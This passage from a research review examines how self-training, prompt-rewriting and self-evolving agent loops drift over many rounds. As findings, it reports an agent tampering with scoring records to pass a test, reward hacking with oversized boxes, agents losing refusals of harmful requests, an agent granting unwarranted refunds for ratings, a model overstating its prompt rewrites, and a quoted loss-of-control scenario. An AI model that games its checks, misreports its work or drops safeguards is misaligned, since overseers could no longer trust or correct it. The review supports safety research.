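1. Train a small language model on all the questions and answers from round t − 1. The researchers used Pythia, with 160 million parameters.
2. Use it to score the text from round t − 1 and the text from round t. The score, ℓ, is the average negative log-probability per token, so text that the small model finds surprising scores higher.
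3. Subtract: C_t = ℓ(round t) − ℓ(round t − 1).

C_t is zero when the two rounds contain the same kind of text. In the plain loop, it reached zero in round three, one round before accuracy peaked. In all six loops, it fell below a tenth of its first-round value one to four rounds before accuracy peaked.

The researchers turned this into a rule that stops the run once C_t has stayed below that level for two rounds. Under this rule, the six models would have averaged 46.3% accuracy, compared with 39.0% after fifteen rounds. They would have averaged 47.0% if each run had ended when accuracy stopped improving on a set of problems with known answers, and 47.2% if the best round had been picked in hindsight. A developer with a reliable test should therefore use it, but C_t is a good substitute when no answers are available.

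The measure can fail when the task changes. In one run, the researchers switched the loop from maths to programming but kept a small model trained on the maths data, and the alarm came two rounds after the peak. When they retrained the small model on the first round of programming data, the alarm came one round before the peak.

A value of zero doesn't mean that the model has stopped changing. If the small model fits the previous round perfectly,

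C_t = KL(p_t ‖ p_{t−1}) + H(p_t) − H(p_{t−1}),

where p_t is the distribution of text in round t and H is its entropy. The KL term grows as the text changes, but the entropy terms contribute a negative amount when the text becomes less varied, and the two can cancel. Suppose that half the answers in one round flatter the user and that 90% do so in the next. If that is the only difference, the KL divergence is 0.37 and the entropy falls by 0.37, so C_t is zero. The small model isn't surprised by the extra flattery because it had already seen plenty. An alarm based on C_t can therefore warn that more training is unlikely to help, but it would not show that the model had become a flatterer.

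### Question quality that held up for four rounds

In R-Zero, the labels became less accurate from the second round, so researchers could have detected the problem in a short study. There was much less warning with Marvo, a later method adapted from R-Zero. Yang, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *Self-Evolving Visual Agent via Margin Reward*, used Marvo to train models to answer questions about images with tools, such as code that enlarges a small detail. The challenger writes a multiple-choice question and an answer for an unlabelled image. The challenger's main reward is the solver's accuracy with tools minus its accuracy without them. A question that the solver answers correctly 75% of the time with tools and 25% without earns 0.5. The solver then trains on questions that it sometimes gets right and sometimes wrong.

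The main results cover three rounds. A 7-billion-parameter model's average over seven benchmarks rose from 36.6% to 40.1%, 41.6% and 43.7%, with no sign of a limit. When the researchers extended the loop to eight rounds, performance became unstable:

| Benchmark | Round 5 | Round 6 | Round 7 | Round 8 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| WeMath (maths with diagrams) | 63.2 | 62.1 | 64.2 | 64.3 |
| MathVision-Mini (competition maths with figures) | 27.3 | 24.0 | 23.4 | 23.7 |
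| V* (finding small details) | 77.5 | 78.5 | 72.3 | 74.4 |
| TIR-Bench (tasks that require tools) | 21.7 | 20.7 | 21.1 | 21.0 |

The paper describes every benchmark as peaking by round six, but WeMath was highest in round eight. Some of the declines are also small. The fall on V* from round six to round eight amounts to about eight of its 191 questions, and the change on TIR-Bench is well within the noise. By themselves, these scores are fairly weak evidence that the model got worse.

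There is much stronger evidence that the answers supplied with the training questions got worse. The researchers checked them with a larger model, Qwen3.8-27B, which judged 68.5% correct in round one and 67.1% in round four. The figure then fell to 58.7% in round five and below 47% in round six, and ended at 43.6%. Each round used up to 1,280 questions, so chance can't explain a fall of that size. Checker errors could account for part of it, since the checker may have made more mistakes if the questions became harder.

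Marvo keeps a question only if the solver agrees with the challenger's answer at least sometimes. The researchers suggest that this filter stopped working once both models had drifted, because two models with the same faults can agree on a wrong answer.

The relevant quantity changed very little over the first four rounds, then fell by more than 20 points over the next two. Even someone tracking it would have had little reason to expect the drop. This is the clearest case in these studies of a problem that careful analysis of a three-round run could not have revealed.

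### Nine generations without a decline

Other loops showed no decline for as long as researchers ran them. In *Learning from Synthetic Data without Model Collapse in Iterative Instruction Tuning*, Luo, Huang and colleagues (2026) ran a method called KITE for nine generations on a 3-billion-parameter Llama model. Scores on all four maths and science benchmarks rose in every generation, though the gains gradually shrank.

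At the start of each generation, the system tests the current model on problems with known answers to estimate which skills it lacks. The model then writes 2,000 new questions that target those skills, using a sampling method that favours less predictable wording. It answers each question ten times, and the system keeps 500 questions on which the plausible answers disagree moderately. Questions with no disagreement are probably too easy, or the model is confidently wrong about them, and those with extreme disagreement are probably too hard. Another company's model, GPT-5-mini, verifies the answers.

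The model's average score rose modestly over five generations, from 46.3% to 48.4%. Training on the original human-written data alone gave 47.5%, so the model's own questions accounted for a little under half of the improvement.

KITE is good evidence that a model can train on its own questions for many generations without getting worse. It is weaker evidence about loops that run without help, because its design limits how errors could build up. Each generation starts from the original model, so changes to the weights do not carry over. The outside verifier also keeps many wrong answers out of the training data. Luo and colleagues acknowledge this limit and describe their work as a study of self-generated questions rather than of pure closed-loop self-improvement.

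The method also keeps all its earlier data, including the human-written set, which, according to the theory of Gerstgrasser and colleagues, limits the growth of random error. The choice of data also mattered. In a separate test, the researchers repeatedly trained an 8B Llama model on text it had generated from Wikipedia articles. With ordinary sampling at high randomness, the model got worse at predicting real text in each of five generations. With KITE's way of generating and selecting text, its performance stayed stable.

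Particular skills could still get worse while benchmark scores rose. Before they designed KITE, Luo and colleagues trained the 8B model on ordinary synthetic data and estimated its mastery of different parts of GSM8K. Skills that were already strong, such as handling data and money, tended to improve, while weak ones, including algebra and scheduling, got worse. The estimates are rough, because a language model labelled the skills each problem required and no expert checked the labels. The researchers did not repeat the estimates after training with KITE, so they can't say whether the same pattern occurred over its nine generations.

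### A judge that changes every round

The loops described so far check answers against known solutions, a majority vote or another model's answer. *RemoteZero* (Yao, Liu and colleagues, 2026) used a judge that changes with the model it grades. The paper trained an 8-billion-parameter Qwen3-VL model to find places in aerial images that meet a practical need, such as somewhere for a helicopter to land in an emergency. The model draws a box on the image, and the judge assesses whether a crop of that area, with a small margin, meets the need. The reward is the judge's confidence that it does, minus a penalty for boxes that cover too much of the image.

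An outside model judges at the start. After that, each round's judge is a frozen copy of the previous round's model, so the standard can change between rounds but not within one.

The researchers measured success against boxes drawn by people, which were not used in the reward. The share of the model's boxes that overlapped sufficiently with the human ones rose from 63.2% after the first round to 71.3% after the sixth, though the last round added only 0.5 percentage points. This is evidence that a changing judge does not always ruin a loop within six rounds.

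Yao and colleagues blame the plateau on the fixed set of training queries. In a second experiment, they doubled the amount of data with each new version of the model, and accuracy kept rising substantially. Their explanation is plausible, but they didn't test it directly by adding data to a model that had already levelled off. Instead, they started with a small sample of the same collection and enlarged it, so the early versions had less to learn from than the model in the six-round run. Some of the later gains may simply have made up for that.

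The judge also appeared to improve as the data grew, but it may instead have become more lenient. The measure was its confidence in areas that people had marked as correct, which would also rise if the judge became more willing to accept any area. When the researchers tested it on areas without a suitable target, its confidence averaged only 9%, which is reassuring. Repeating that test after every round would show whether the judge was becoming more lenient.

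One form of reward hacking appeared, and the researchers blocked it with a hand-designed penalty for large boxes. Without the penalty, the model could earn a high reward by drawing an oversized box that was likely to contain the target, and its accuracy was 65.9% instead of 71.3%. The penalty worked because the researchers knew what to look for, and a longer run might produce a trick they had not anticipated.

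Both KITE and RemoteZero depend on outside information, either verified answers or a supply of real images and queries. *When Updating Stops Being Learning* gives a theoretical reason why this helps. If a loop receives no outside information about an ability, the weights after a round can't contain more information about it than the weights before. Accuracy can still rise for a while, because the model may learn to make better use of what it already has. But outside information isn't enough. The plain loop received correct answers for fifteen rounds and declined the most of the six.

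### Hundreds of steps on majority votes

Online reinforcement-learning runs are easier to measure in steps than in rounds. In *Can Large Reasoning Models Self-Train?*, Shafayat, Tajwar and colleagues (2025) trained a 7-billion-parameter Qwen2.5-Math model long enough to see its performance rise and then fall. At each step, the model answered 16 maths problems 32 times each and, as in R-Zero, was rewarded for answers that matched its most common answer to each problem. For comparison, the researchers also trained the same model with rewards based on the correct answers.

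Early in training, the majority-vote version and the version with correct answers performed almost identically on unseen competition problems. On two of the three training sets, the majority-vote version matched the other version's best score. On the third, a set of 17,398 problems called DAPO, it performed similarly until between steps 400 and 600. Then its accuracy collapsed, while the version with correct answers continued to improve slowly.

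A study that ended at step 300, the length of Zhong and colleagues' reinforcement-learning runs, could have concluded that correct answers were unnecessary.

Repeated training data can't explain the collapse on DAPO, because the model peaked before it had seen every problem once. At 16 problems a step, one pass through the set takes nearly 1,100 steps. On another training set, with 12,000 problems, the collapse came only after more than two passes, or about 1,500 steps.

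After the collapse, the model's outputs were a string of nearly random text followed by almost the same final answer to every problem. The theory of majority voting predicts that a model will become certain of its leading answer to each question. This model instead reached agreement in a simpler way, by giving answers that did not depend on the question.

A model would have difficulty recovering once all 32 of its answers match, because they earn the same reward and give it nothing to learn from. Only a very weak penalty for moving away from the seed model would still pull it back.

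This collapse was easy to detect, even without any correct answers, because the model's reward and its KL divergence from the seed both jumped when accuracy fell. The slow decline of the plain loop, by contrast, did not show up in the usual signals. Shafayat and colleagues recommend keeping a small set of problems with known answers and stopping when accuracy on them begins to fall, which would work for either kind of decline.

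R-Zero ran for 60 steps rather than 400, but it used batches of 128. If each item in a batch is a separate question, its 4B model had processed about 7,700 questions when it declined. Shafayat and colleagues' model had processed between 6,400 and 9,600 when it peaked, so neither run was clearly longer by this measure. The match may be a coincidence, since the models and questions were different.

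### The same number of steps can mean different things

How soon training stops being useful also depends on the model. In *When Can LLMs Learn to Reason with Weak Supervision?*, Rahman, Shen and colleagues (2026) trained several models on only eight maths problems, with correct answers as the reward. The reward first reached 99% of its maximum after 302 steps for a 1.5-billion-parameter Qwen model with extra training in maths, 170 for a general Qwen model of the same size, and 55 for a 3-billion-parameter Llama model. A 100-step experiment would therefore have ended before either Qwen model reached that point, but after the Llama model had.

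The models that took longer to reach the maximum reward generally did better on new problems. The Llama models reached it sooner by memorising the training examples. They also kept giving more varied answers than the Qwen models, which is further evidence that variety alone is a poor sign of a healthy run. The models that learned something general differed from the others in that their written reasoning supported their answers.

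Rahman and colleagues also tested the effect of wrong training answers. For the Llama model in maths, the reward curve looked much the same whether all the answers were right or 90% were wrong, but performance on new problems got worse once at least half were wrong. R-Zero's labels reached that error rate in its third round, according to Gemini's check. The comparison with R-Zero is loose because it used Qwen models, which coped better with wrong answers in maths. Still, the Llama result shows that a healthy reward curve is little evidence that the labels are correct.

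Results from one family of models may therefore not carry over to another. In the same study, Qwen models learned from self-supervised rewards in maths and science, but Llama models did so only after extra training on worked-out reasoning. Most of the longer runs described here used Qwen models and maths problems. A loop in another subject, or with a less well-prepared model, might stop improving much earlier.

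### Lost skills and changed values

All of these runs used models with no more than 8 billion parameters, and nearly all of the tasks had a definite correct answer. Larger models may train for longer before they decline. In R-Zero, the decline came later in larger models, but the sizes ranged only from 0.6 to 4 billion parameters, which is too narrow a range to predict what would happen with a model hundreds of times larger.

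The researchers also measured success mainly by accuracy. Their results show that a loop can make a model less competent, but none of the researchers tested whether these training runs had changed the model's values.

There is little evidence about behaviour, but it is mildly reassuring. *Iterative Finetuning Is Mostly Idempotent* (Roe and colleagues, 2026), cited by Luo and colleagues, found that a model's behavioural traits mostly stabilised when it was trained repeatedly on its own outputs. That counts against the idea that every small bias will grow with each round. But training a model only to imitate itself creates no particular pressure to strengthen a trait. A judge that consistently preferred flattering answers would create pressure towards flattery, which might then keep growing.

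## What happened when models rewrote their own prompts or code many times?

Some self-improvement loops edit a model's instructions, memory or surrounding code without changing its weights. Rounds without training usually take less compute, and researchers have run such loops for 20, 80 and 150 rounds. Several of these studies examined values or safety, which most of the training studies did not. The values that models wrote into their own instructions were fairly stable. But agents that learned from their own past work became less likely to refuse harmful requests, in one case within three rounds.

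### Instructions that kept their values but changed their wording

Stroganov (2026), in *When LLMs Modify Themselves*, let six models rewrite their own system prompt, the standing instructions a model reads before each conversation. The prompt started empty. In each round, the model read the current version, drafted a new one and tested the draft in conversations with a copy of itself. It then either adopted the draft or declared itself finished. The experiment used no outside judge or benchmark.

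One version of the task set no goal, another asked the model to make itself happier, and a third asked it to make itself better by its own definition. Each model did each version three times, for a total of 54 runs. The usual limit was 20 rewrites, but Stroganov extended one GPT-4o run to 101.

The length of a run depended more on the model than on the task. Both Claude models declared themselves finished in all nine of their runs, usually within three rewrites, while GPT-4o did so only once. Claude Opus 4.5 rejected 72% of its own drafts, compared with less than 4% for GPT-4o.

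Stroganov then checked whether the rewrites in the "better" runs were improvements. For a sample of these rewrites, the model answered one of its own test questions under the old prompt and again under the new one. The same model, using the old prompt, then chose the better answer without being told which prompt had produced it. It judged each pair in both orders, and a preference counted only if it was the same both times.

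| Model | Runs declared finished (of 9) | New prompt better | Old prompt better | No reliable difference |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 9 | 7 | 1 | 2 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 9 | 4 | 3 | 1 |
| Grok-4 | 6 | 4 | 4 | 12 |
| GPT-5.1 | 4 | 3 | 8 | 7 |
| Gemini-3 Pro | 2 | not tested | not tested | not tested |
| GPT-4o | 1 | 0 | 0 | 20 |

Most of the Claude models' wins came from the first rewrite, which replaced an empty prompt. GPT-5.1's rewrites seem to have made it worse, but a split at least as uneven as its 8 to 3 would occur by chance about 23% of the time. GPT-4o kept adopting changes that made no detectable difference to its answers. In one round, its output described a new prompt as a significant improvement, though the rewrite had kept the eight-section outline and swapped some adjectives and headings.

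The audit compared each of GPT-4o's prompts only with the one before it, so it could miss small changes that add up, as in bio-creep. Stroganov did not compare answers under the first prompt with answers under the last, so GPT-4o's row doesn't show that its behaviour stayed the same over 101 rewrites.

Stroganov had a language model identify the values expressed in the first and last prompts of every run. For every model, honesty, clarity and curiosity each appeared in most runs, and they were already there after the first rewrite. No model adopted deception or the pursuit of power as a value. The wording was much less stable. In the GPT-4o runs that aimed for a better version, about 30% of the distinct words in a typical prompt were new. In 22 of the 54 runs, a rewrite dropped all the words for honesty, helpfulness, safety or uncertainty that an earlier prompt had contained.

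Important changes may also not show up in a list of values. When GPT-4o rewrote its prompt to make itself happier, the third and fourth versions still included a disclaimer that an AI doesn't experience emotions as humans do. By the tenth, the prompt no longer mentioned being an AI, and by the twentieth it described finding deep joy in existence. A study that stopped after three rounds would have missed these changes.

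The study's main limitation, which Stroganov acknowledges, is that it measures the content of the prompts, not the models' behavior. A model could keep honesty in its instructions and still become more likely to deceive people. *MicroVerse* (2026), which tracks how simulated agents revise their written identities, gives a similar warning about changes in stated moral boundaries. Only one of Stroganov's runs went past 20 rewrites, so the evidence for persistence beyond that point comes from one model doing one version of the task.

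### A drift index that can't tell better from worse

*SAHOO* measured changes in a model's answers rather than its instructions. An 8-billion-parameter Qwen3 model revised its answer to each of 189 coding, maths and truthfulness tasks for up to 20 cycles. After each cycle, the system added feedback on the answer to the next prompt. Each task was a separate loop, so the study covers repeated revision of single answers, not a model that changes over its lifetime.

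The paper's Goal Drift Index compares each answer with the model's first answer to the same task, not with the previous one. The index is a weighted sum:

0.38 × change in meaning + 0.29 × change in distribution + 0.21 × change in structure + 0.12 × change in wording.

The change in meaning is the distance between numerical representations of the two answers. The distribution term compares collections of answers in a similar way. The structure term covers features such as length and layout, and the wording term compares how often each word appears.

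The index combines these changes and doesn't show whether any of them is bad. Correcting a wrong answer can raise the index, and so can adding bullet points. Removing "not" from safety advice might barely affect the index, even though it would make the advice dangerous. The index is therefore better at detecting changes in answers than changes in the model's goals.

A loop stops if its index exceeds a threshold, which was 0.44 in the reported results. The paper set its thresholds using 18 tasks of three cycles each, so even this longer study relied on short runs to decide how much drift was acceptable.

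The average index was 0.335. Straight lines fitted to the index over time had an average slope of 0.0509, and they rose for 68 tasks and were flat or falling for 121. The paper's graphs show the index rising early and levelling off after three to five cycles, so extending the lines would probably be misleading. If the slope is per cycle, extending them by ten cycles would add about 0.5 and push the average far past the threshold.

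It is also unclear how many of the loops were long. The paper reports in one place that 27.5% of tasks converged, meaning their scores stopped changing much, and in another that 91.5% did. Its count, 173 of 189 tasks, matches the higher figure, which would mean that most loops ended early. But it also reports 3,780 cycles in total, exactly 20 per task. Until someone resolves this discrepancy, the study is weak evidence about what happens late in a loop.

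The results for truthfulness are more worrying than the average index. Quality scores rose by 18.3% in coding and 16.8% in maths, but by only 3.8% on the truthfulness tasks. All 170 violations of the system's rules also occurred on those tasks, and more than half involved made-up information. Violations were most common in the middle cycles, so a very short run could have missed many of them.

### Eighty versions of a coding agent

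*Darwin Gödel Machine* (Zhang, Hu and colleagues, 2025) describes a coding agent that rewrites its own code. The agent improves the tools and procedures around a fixed language model, for example by adding a more precise way to edit files. The system keeps every version that can still edit code and can build a new version from any of them. Over 80 iterations, the best agent's score on SWE-bench, a set of real software problems, rose from 20% to 50%.

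Each of the eighty iterations adds one version to a family tree, and the line from the original agent to the best one can contain far fewer than eighty successive rewrites. Compounding drift depends on how many changes build on one another, while the total number of iterations measures how widely the system searched.

Zhang and colleagues report a case of reward hacking in a separate run of 150 iterations, where they asked the system to stop agents from claiming to have used tools that they hadn't used. One agent got a perfect score by interfering with the records that the scoring program checked, without solving the problem. It was only two rewrites away from the original agent, but the system had produced more than a hundred other versions first. A short run would probably have missed this hack because the system needed many attempts to find it, not because drift had built up over many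 rounds.

Hiding the scoring code made this kind of cheating less common but did not prevent it. The researchers could see what had happened because the agent's changes were in readable code, but the same trick would be much harder to find in a model's weights. They found no evidence of harmful behaviour in the main runs, but the agents were selected and scored only on coding, so this is limited reassurance about anything else.

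### Agents that became less safe as they learned

More direct evidence comes from agents that save notes on past tasks and consult them later. In *Your Agent May Misevolve*, Shao, Ren and colleagues (2025) had an agent built on a 480-billion-parameter Qwen model fix software bugs for three rounds and record useful strategies. The agent refused 99.4% of requests for harmful code before this, and 54.4% with the strategies in its prompt. Telling it to treat its notes as reference material and make its own decisions raised the refusal rate to 66.9%.

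A second experiment changed the agent's workflow, the sequence of steps it follows, but not its memory. After 20 iterations of optimization on ordinary programming problems, the refusal rate fell from 36.3% to 5.6%. In the final workflow, the agent wrote three answers and chose among them. The selection step could favour a detailed answer to a harmful request over a vaguer, safer one, even though the workflow seems harmless.

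The longest test simulated 100 rounds of customer service, with a safety check every ten rounds. The agent's behaviour was stable until round 60, when it suddenly became much less safe. Some time in the previous ten rounds, the agent had granted an unreasonable refund and received a high rating, then began to associate refunds with good ratings. Reward hacking also appeared suddenly in the SkillOpt loop, in round 16.

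This was a single simulation with only ten test questions at each check, so the timing could easily differ in another run. But it shows how short studies can miss a problem even when drift doesn't build up gradually. If a harmful lesson had a one-in-sixty chance of appearing in each round, a three-round study would encounter it only about 5% of the time.

Agents can also become less safe from harmless experience. In *On Safety Risks in Experience-Driven Self-Evolving Agents*, Zhao, Zhang and colleagues (2026) gave agents memories drawn only from harmless tasks. They tested seven models on three safety benchmarks, and the rate of unsafe behaviour rose in all 21 combinations, by about 2 to 14 percentage points. Adding the same amount of text without the memories usually had little effect, so longer prompts don't explain the change. The researchers argue that agents learned from the memories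 how to complete tasks but not when to refuse them.

Most of the increase in the unsafe rate came early, and the rate then levelled off. In a run of more than 800 steps, one agent's unsafe rate went from about 52% to just over 55%. This is weak evidence for the gradual, compounding change that Zhao and colleagues describe. The test had 657 cases, so if the two results were separate samples, the standard error of the difference would be about 2.8 points, which is close to the size of the rise. The effect might level off because the agent, in the standard set-up, consults only three notes at a time, however many it has saved. Letting it consult more made it less safe.

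A good habit trained into a model beforehand doesn't always last. Han, Xiong and colleagues (2025), in *Alignment Tipping Process*, trained a 4-billion-parameter Qwen model to use a coding tool for maths, then gave it five rounds of easy problems that it could usually solve without the tool. Its use of the tool on hard problems fell from 57.3% to 17.2%, and its accuracy on them fell from 59.2% to 45.2%. Its weights didn't change during those rounds; it only saw a growing record of its own successes without the tool.

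Long runs are rare in this area too. *MemEvoBench* (2026), a benchmark for studying how an agent's memory becomes less safe with use, has only three rounds.

### What changes when the weights can change

These loops have some of the same weaknesses as self-training. A model may approve its own useless changes, and a system that searches for a high score may find a way to cheat. But because the weights are fixed, deleting everything the agent has written restores the original model, a protection that self-training lacks.

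Undoing only some of the changes to a model may not restore its original behaviour. *Layered Mutability* (2026) describes an experiment in which GPT-4.1-mini built up memories under an edited description of itself. Its original behaviour did not return when the original description was restored but the memories were kept.

A model with fixed weights may also keep rewriting its instructions to match its usual values. Stroganov asked five of the models about their values without a rewriting loop, and each model's final prompts were closer to its own answers than to any other model's. This fits Griffiths and Kalish's theory of iterated learning, which applies less well once training changes the weights. The fact that honesty persisted in rewritten prompts is therefore weak evidence that it would survive many rounds of self-training.

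The loss of safety may carry over better, because Shao and colleagues also found it in self-training. They trained two 7-billion-parameter models with the *Absolute Zero* method for 200 steps and tested them every ten. The models' responses to harmful requests gradually became less safe. Extra safety training after one *Absolute Zero* model had finished raised its share of safe responses only from 59.5% to 62.75%, still below its original level.

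## How far do short results carry over to long-running autonomous improvement?

Suppose a developer tests a self-training loop for three rounds, finds nothing wrong, and then leaves it to run for three hundred with little human input. The developer is assuming that a loop that looked sound over the short run will stay sound over the long one. Four things have to hold for that to be a safe bet:

- The model keeps changing along the curve that the early rounds suggested.
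- The reward stays as accurate in round 300 as it was in round three.
- The model in the long run, which is probably much larger, behaves like the small one in the study.
- Someone notices bad rounds and undoes them as reliably as the researchers did.

Good evidence supports the assumption about the curve in one setting, reinforcement learning on problems with known answers. The assumptions about reward, size and oversight are less certain.

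### Predicting the end of a run from its beginning

The best case for extrapolation comes from Khatri, Madaan and colleagues' *The Art of Scaling Reinforcement Learning Compute for LLMs* (2025). They spent more than 400,000 GPU-hours (hours of work by one graphics processor) training models mainly on maths problems with known answers. Every 100 steps, they measured the pass rate, the share of attempts that were correct, on 1,000 problems kept out of training. They then fitted this curve:

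R = R₀ + (A − R₀) / (1 + (C_mid/C)^B)

R is the pass rate after an amount of computing C, and R₀ is the starting pass rate. A is the ceiling on the pass rate, C_mid is the amount of computing needed for half of the total gain, and B sets how steeply the curve rises. With B at 1, a model has made two thirds of its total gain at twice C_mid and 91% at ten times C_mid.

In the largest test, an 8-billion-parameter model trained for 100,000 GPU-hours, or 7,400 steps. A curve fitted to the first 50,000 GPU-hours closely predicted the rest. For Scout, a larger Llama 4 model, the first 16,000 GPU-hours were used to predict performance up to 45,000.

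The ScaleRL recipe combines existing measures that keep training stable and efficient. It cuts off overlong reasoning and drops problems on which all the model's attempts earn the same reward. It also caps the influence of text that the current model is much more likely to write than the earlier version that produced it. Computing the model's final layer at higher numerical precision raised the estimated ceiling from 52% to 61%, so a detail that many papers would leave out can change the long-run result.

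*ProRL* (2025) is an earlier case of long training, at about 2,100 steps judging by Khatri and colleagues' comparison with their own run. It extended GRPO with a KL penalty, periodic resets of the reference model and a wide range of tasks. According to the summary *Prolonged Reinforcement Learning Expands Reasoning Boundaries in Large Language* (2025), *ProRL* argued that earlier studies had underestimated reinforcement learning by stopping after a few hundred steps. Its model found ways of reasoning that the base model did not produce even with many attempts. NVIDIA's *Scaling LLM Reinforcement Learning with Prolonged Training Using ProRL v2* reports sustained gains from a second version, which trained a 1.5-billion-parameter model past 3,000 steps in five domains.

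These results show that a model can train for a long time without breaking down. But the predictions extrapolate to only twice the computing in one case and nearly three times in the other, while a developer going from three rounds to three hundred needs a prediction for about a hundred times as much.

The fits also needed a lot of data. Khatri and colleagues usually left out the first 1,500 GPU-hours because including them made the fits less stable. In their largest run, that is about 110 steps. R-Zero's solver had only 45 steps in three rounds, so by step count its whole experiment would fit inside the part they discarded. (The comparison is rough, since steps differ in size.)

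The start of such a curve is weak evidence of where it ends, just as three rounds can't distinguish steady drift from compounding drift. *How RL Reshapes LLM Reasoning* (2026) found that the plateau usually appears so late that most experiments never reach it. A simpler law, in which every doubling of compute adds the same amount, also fitted the data, and both laws had an average R² above 0.99. Their long-run predictions differ greatly because the simpler law has no ceiling. Predictions in maths were reliable up to about twice the compute used for the fit, but less reliable in coding and planning.

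Predictability also depended on choosing a stable recipe. Khatri and colleagues stopped their early comparisons at 3,500 to 4,000 GPU-hours because some design choices destabilised training beyond that point, and they ran only the stable ones for longer. Some methods that did better with little compute fell behind when more was used. Their curve can only rise and level off, so it cannot predict a decline. The plain loop in *When Updating Stops Being Learning* also trained on known answers, and it ended at 28.9% accuracy, whereas a curve of this kind fitted to its first four rounds would have predicted roughly 43% or more.

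### A forecast of accuracy is not a forecast of drift

Khatri and colleagues tested their models on held-out problems similar to the training problems and on other reasoning tasks, such as a maths competition. A model could become more evasive or more likely to flatter people without any change in those scores.

The measures that stabilized the ScaleRL and *ProRL* runs don't keep the model close to its seed. ScaleRL builds on a version of GRPO with no KL penalty. *ProRL* has a KL penalty but resets the reference model, so the total distance from the seed can keep growing, as in *DeepSeekMath*. That freedom may have helped the models keep learning, but it also means that nothing in the training objective limited how far they could move in ways that nobody scored.

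Grading against known answers also prevents the judge from becoming more lenient, which was the clearest form of drift in the short studies. The stability of ScaleRL and *ProRL* is therefore weak evidence about loops in which the model grades itself or majority-vote loops like the one that collapsed in Shafayat and colleagues' experiment.

### Self-generated labels against true ones

*On the Generalization Gap in Self-Evolving Language Model Reasoning* (Qi, Baby and colleagues, 2026) offers the most direct comparison of the two kinds of reward. It uses logic puzzles in which each person in a group either always lies or always tells the truth, and the model must work out who is who. Adding people makes a puzzle harder. Each puzzle has exactly one solution, so the researchers could train one model with rewards based on its own verdicts and another with rewards based on the correct solution.

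In the self-judged version, a model writes several solutions and judges each one several times. A solution counts as good if the share of favourable verdicts reaches a threshold, and as bad if the share of unfavourable verdicts does. The model then trains with DPO on pairs of good and bad solutions, leaving out unclear cases. The puzzles are the only outside information in the loop.

Gemma 3 4B, a small Google model, solved 31.0% of the test puzzles before training. One round of self-judged training on puzzles with two or three people raised this to 40.7%, and one round with true labels instead raised it to 46.6%. A second round, on puzzles with four or five people, raised the scores to 44.8% and 53.3% respectively.

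Qi and colleagues compare all their self-judged results with the 53.3%, which gives a gap of about 8 to 13 points. This comparison is a little unfair for the model with only one self-judged round, because the 53.3% comes from a model that had two rounds and was trained on harder puzzles. Between models with matching training, the gap is about 6 points after one round and 8.5 after two. A gap that grows with each round would matter a great deal for long runs, but the puzzles also became harder, and the experiment can't separate the effect of harder puzzles from that of an extra round.

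Repeating the loop on the same easy puzzles soon stopped helping. With the best of four threshold settings in each round, accuracy was 40.7% after one round, 43.3% after two and 44.1% after three. But the average over all four settings was 42.2% in round two and 42.4% in round three, so the third round may have added nothing.

At least in this short experiment, later true labels made up for a self-judged round. A model that judged itself in the first round and had true labels in the second reached 53.3% accuracy, the same as the model that had true labels throughout.

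Self-judging helped much less with ordinary reasoning problems, some of which have no answer that a program can check. After training on 20,000 of these, the 4B model gained 1.6 points on a set of competition maths problems and 2.9 on questions about tables, while its score on GSM8K barely changed. Qi and colleagues suspect that the model could not tell sound solutions from plausible but flawed ones, but they couldn't rule out that the training problems were a poor match for the tests.

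### Does a larger model solve the problem?

On the same puzzles, larger models made much better use of their own judgments. The table compares the best single self-judged round with one round using true labels. For the two larger models, the best method had the model criticise and revise its own solutions.

| Model | Before training | Best self-judged round | True labels | Share of the true-label gain |
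|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3 1B | 7.8% | 8.4% | 12.5% | 13% |
| Gemma 3 4B | 31.0% | 42.2% | 46.6% | 72% |
| Gemma 3 12B | 47.5% | 52.8% | 53.6% | 87% |

The 12B model came within a point of the result with true labels. The 1B model gained almost nothing, and its revisions often made correct solutions incorrect. If the trend continued, much larger models might hardly need true labels for tasks like these.

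However, every model in the table trained on puzzles of the same difficulty, and a long loop is supposed to move on to harder tasks. How well the loop works depends on how good the judge is relative to the task. The 4B model learned to solve the easiest puzzles more often, but it still solved only about a fifth of the puzzles with six to eight people. Even the 27B model had trouble verifying solutions. A developer who scales up the model and the tasks together could therefore end up with the same gap between the judge's ability and the difficulty of the tasks.

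Qi and colleagues also found that training helped the 4B model on its first attempt but hardly changed its chance of finding a correct answer in 32 attempts. Wu and colleagues similarly concluded that training in loops that checked answers mostly improves a model's choice among answers it can already produce. *ProRL* suggests a possible objection, that such studies stop too soon. However, its runs had both more steps and a reward based on known answers, so they don't show that a self-judged loop would discover new abilities if it ran for longer.

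### How short runs can mislead in either direction

Short runs probably understate the risk. Slow drift takes time to become detectable. The reward may also get worse as the tasks get harder, which happened with R-Zero's pseudo-labels. And if *ProRL* is right that long training produces new strategies, it could also produce new ways to cheat, and a safety test in round three can only catch those the model has found by then.

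In a report quoted by The Decoder, Anthropic warns that if AI systems fully took over their own improvement, rare cases of misalignment might compound, "growing more frequent but less understood until we lose control of them". This is a scenario rather than a finding, and Anthropic gives no rate at which it would happen.

There are also good reasons to think published loops overstate the risk. Researchers often keep them deliberately simple. Qi and colleagues gave their model only prompts, to isolate the effect of self-judging, and they note that outside tools, stronger judges or several models might do better. The largest model in R-Zero's long test also lasted longer than the smallest, although even the largest had only 4 billion parameters.

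Researchers who want to see a loop fail keep training it after it starts to get worse. A developer who wants a good model would stop, go back to an earlier version, or add fresh data. Fresh data may have helped the changing judge in RemoteZero. The late round of true labels in Qi and colleagues' experiment suggests that a developer can also repair a shortfall without discarding the self-trained model.

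These remedies work best against the failures that are easiest to detect. A developer who tests each version on problems with known answers will notice a fall in accuracy and know which version to restore. Candour and willingness to accept correction have no comparable set of right answers, and the finding that models kept honesty in the prompts they wrote for themselves comes from loops that did not change the weights. So the short studies probably overstate the threat that a collapse in ability poses to a careful developer. They offer much less reassurance about gradual changes in behaviour, because a developer can't undo a change that no test detected.

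### How much of AI research does AI now do?

Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, defines recursive self-improvement as an AI system designing and developing its own successor fully autonomously. "We are not there yet," the company writes in *When AI builds itself*. But it delegates a growing share of the work to AI and has begun to publish figures on that share.

In September 2026, Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* proposed tracking how much AI research AI performs, how well people can oversee AI agents, and how a company divides its computing power. The Chinese technology outlet IT之家 reported the results in *Anthropic：Claude已主导26%内部AI研发工作* (2026). Claude led about 26% of Anthropic's AI research and development in August, up from less than 1% in February. "Led" means Claude could do most of a task from a high-level instruction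 while a person supervised. Claude did none of the measured work fully autonomously, but it was at least a collaborator in more than 90% of it.

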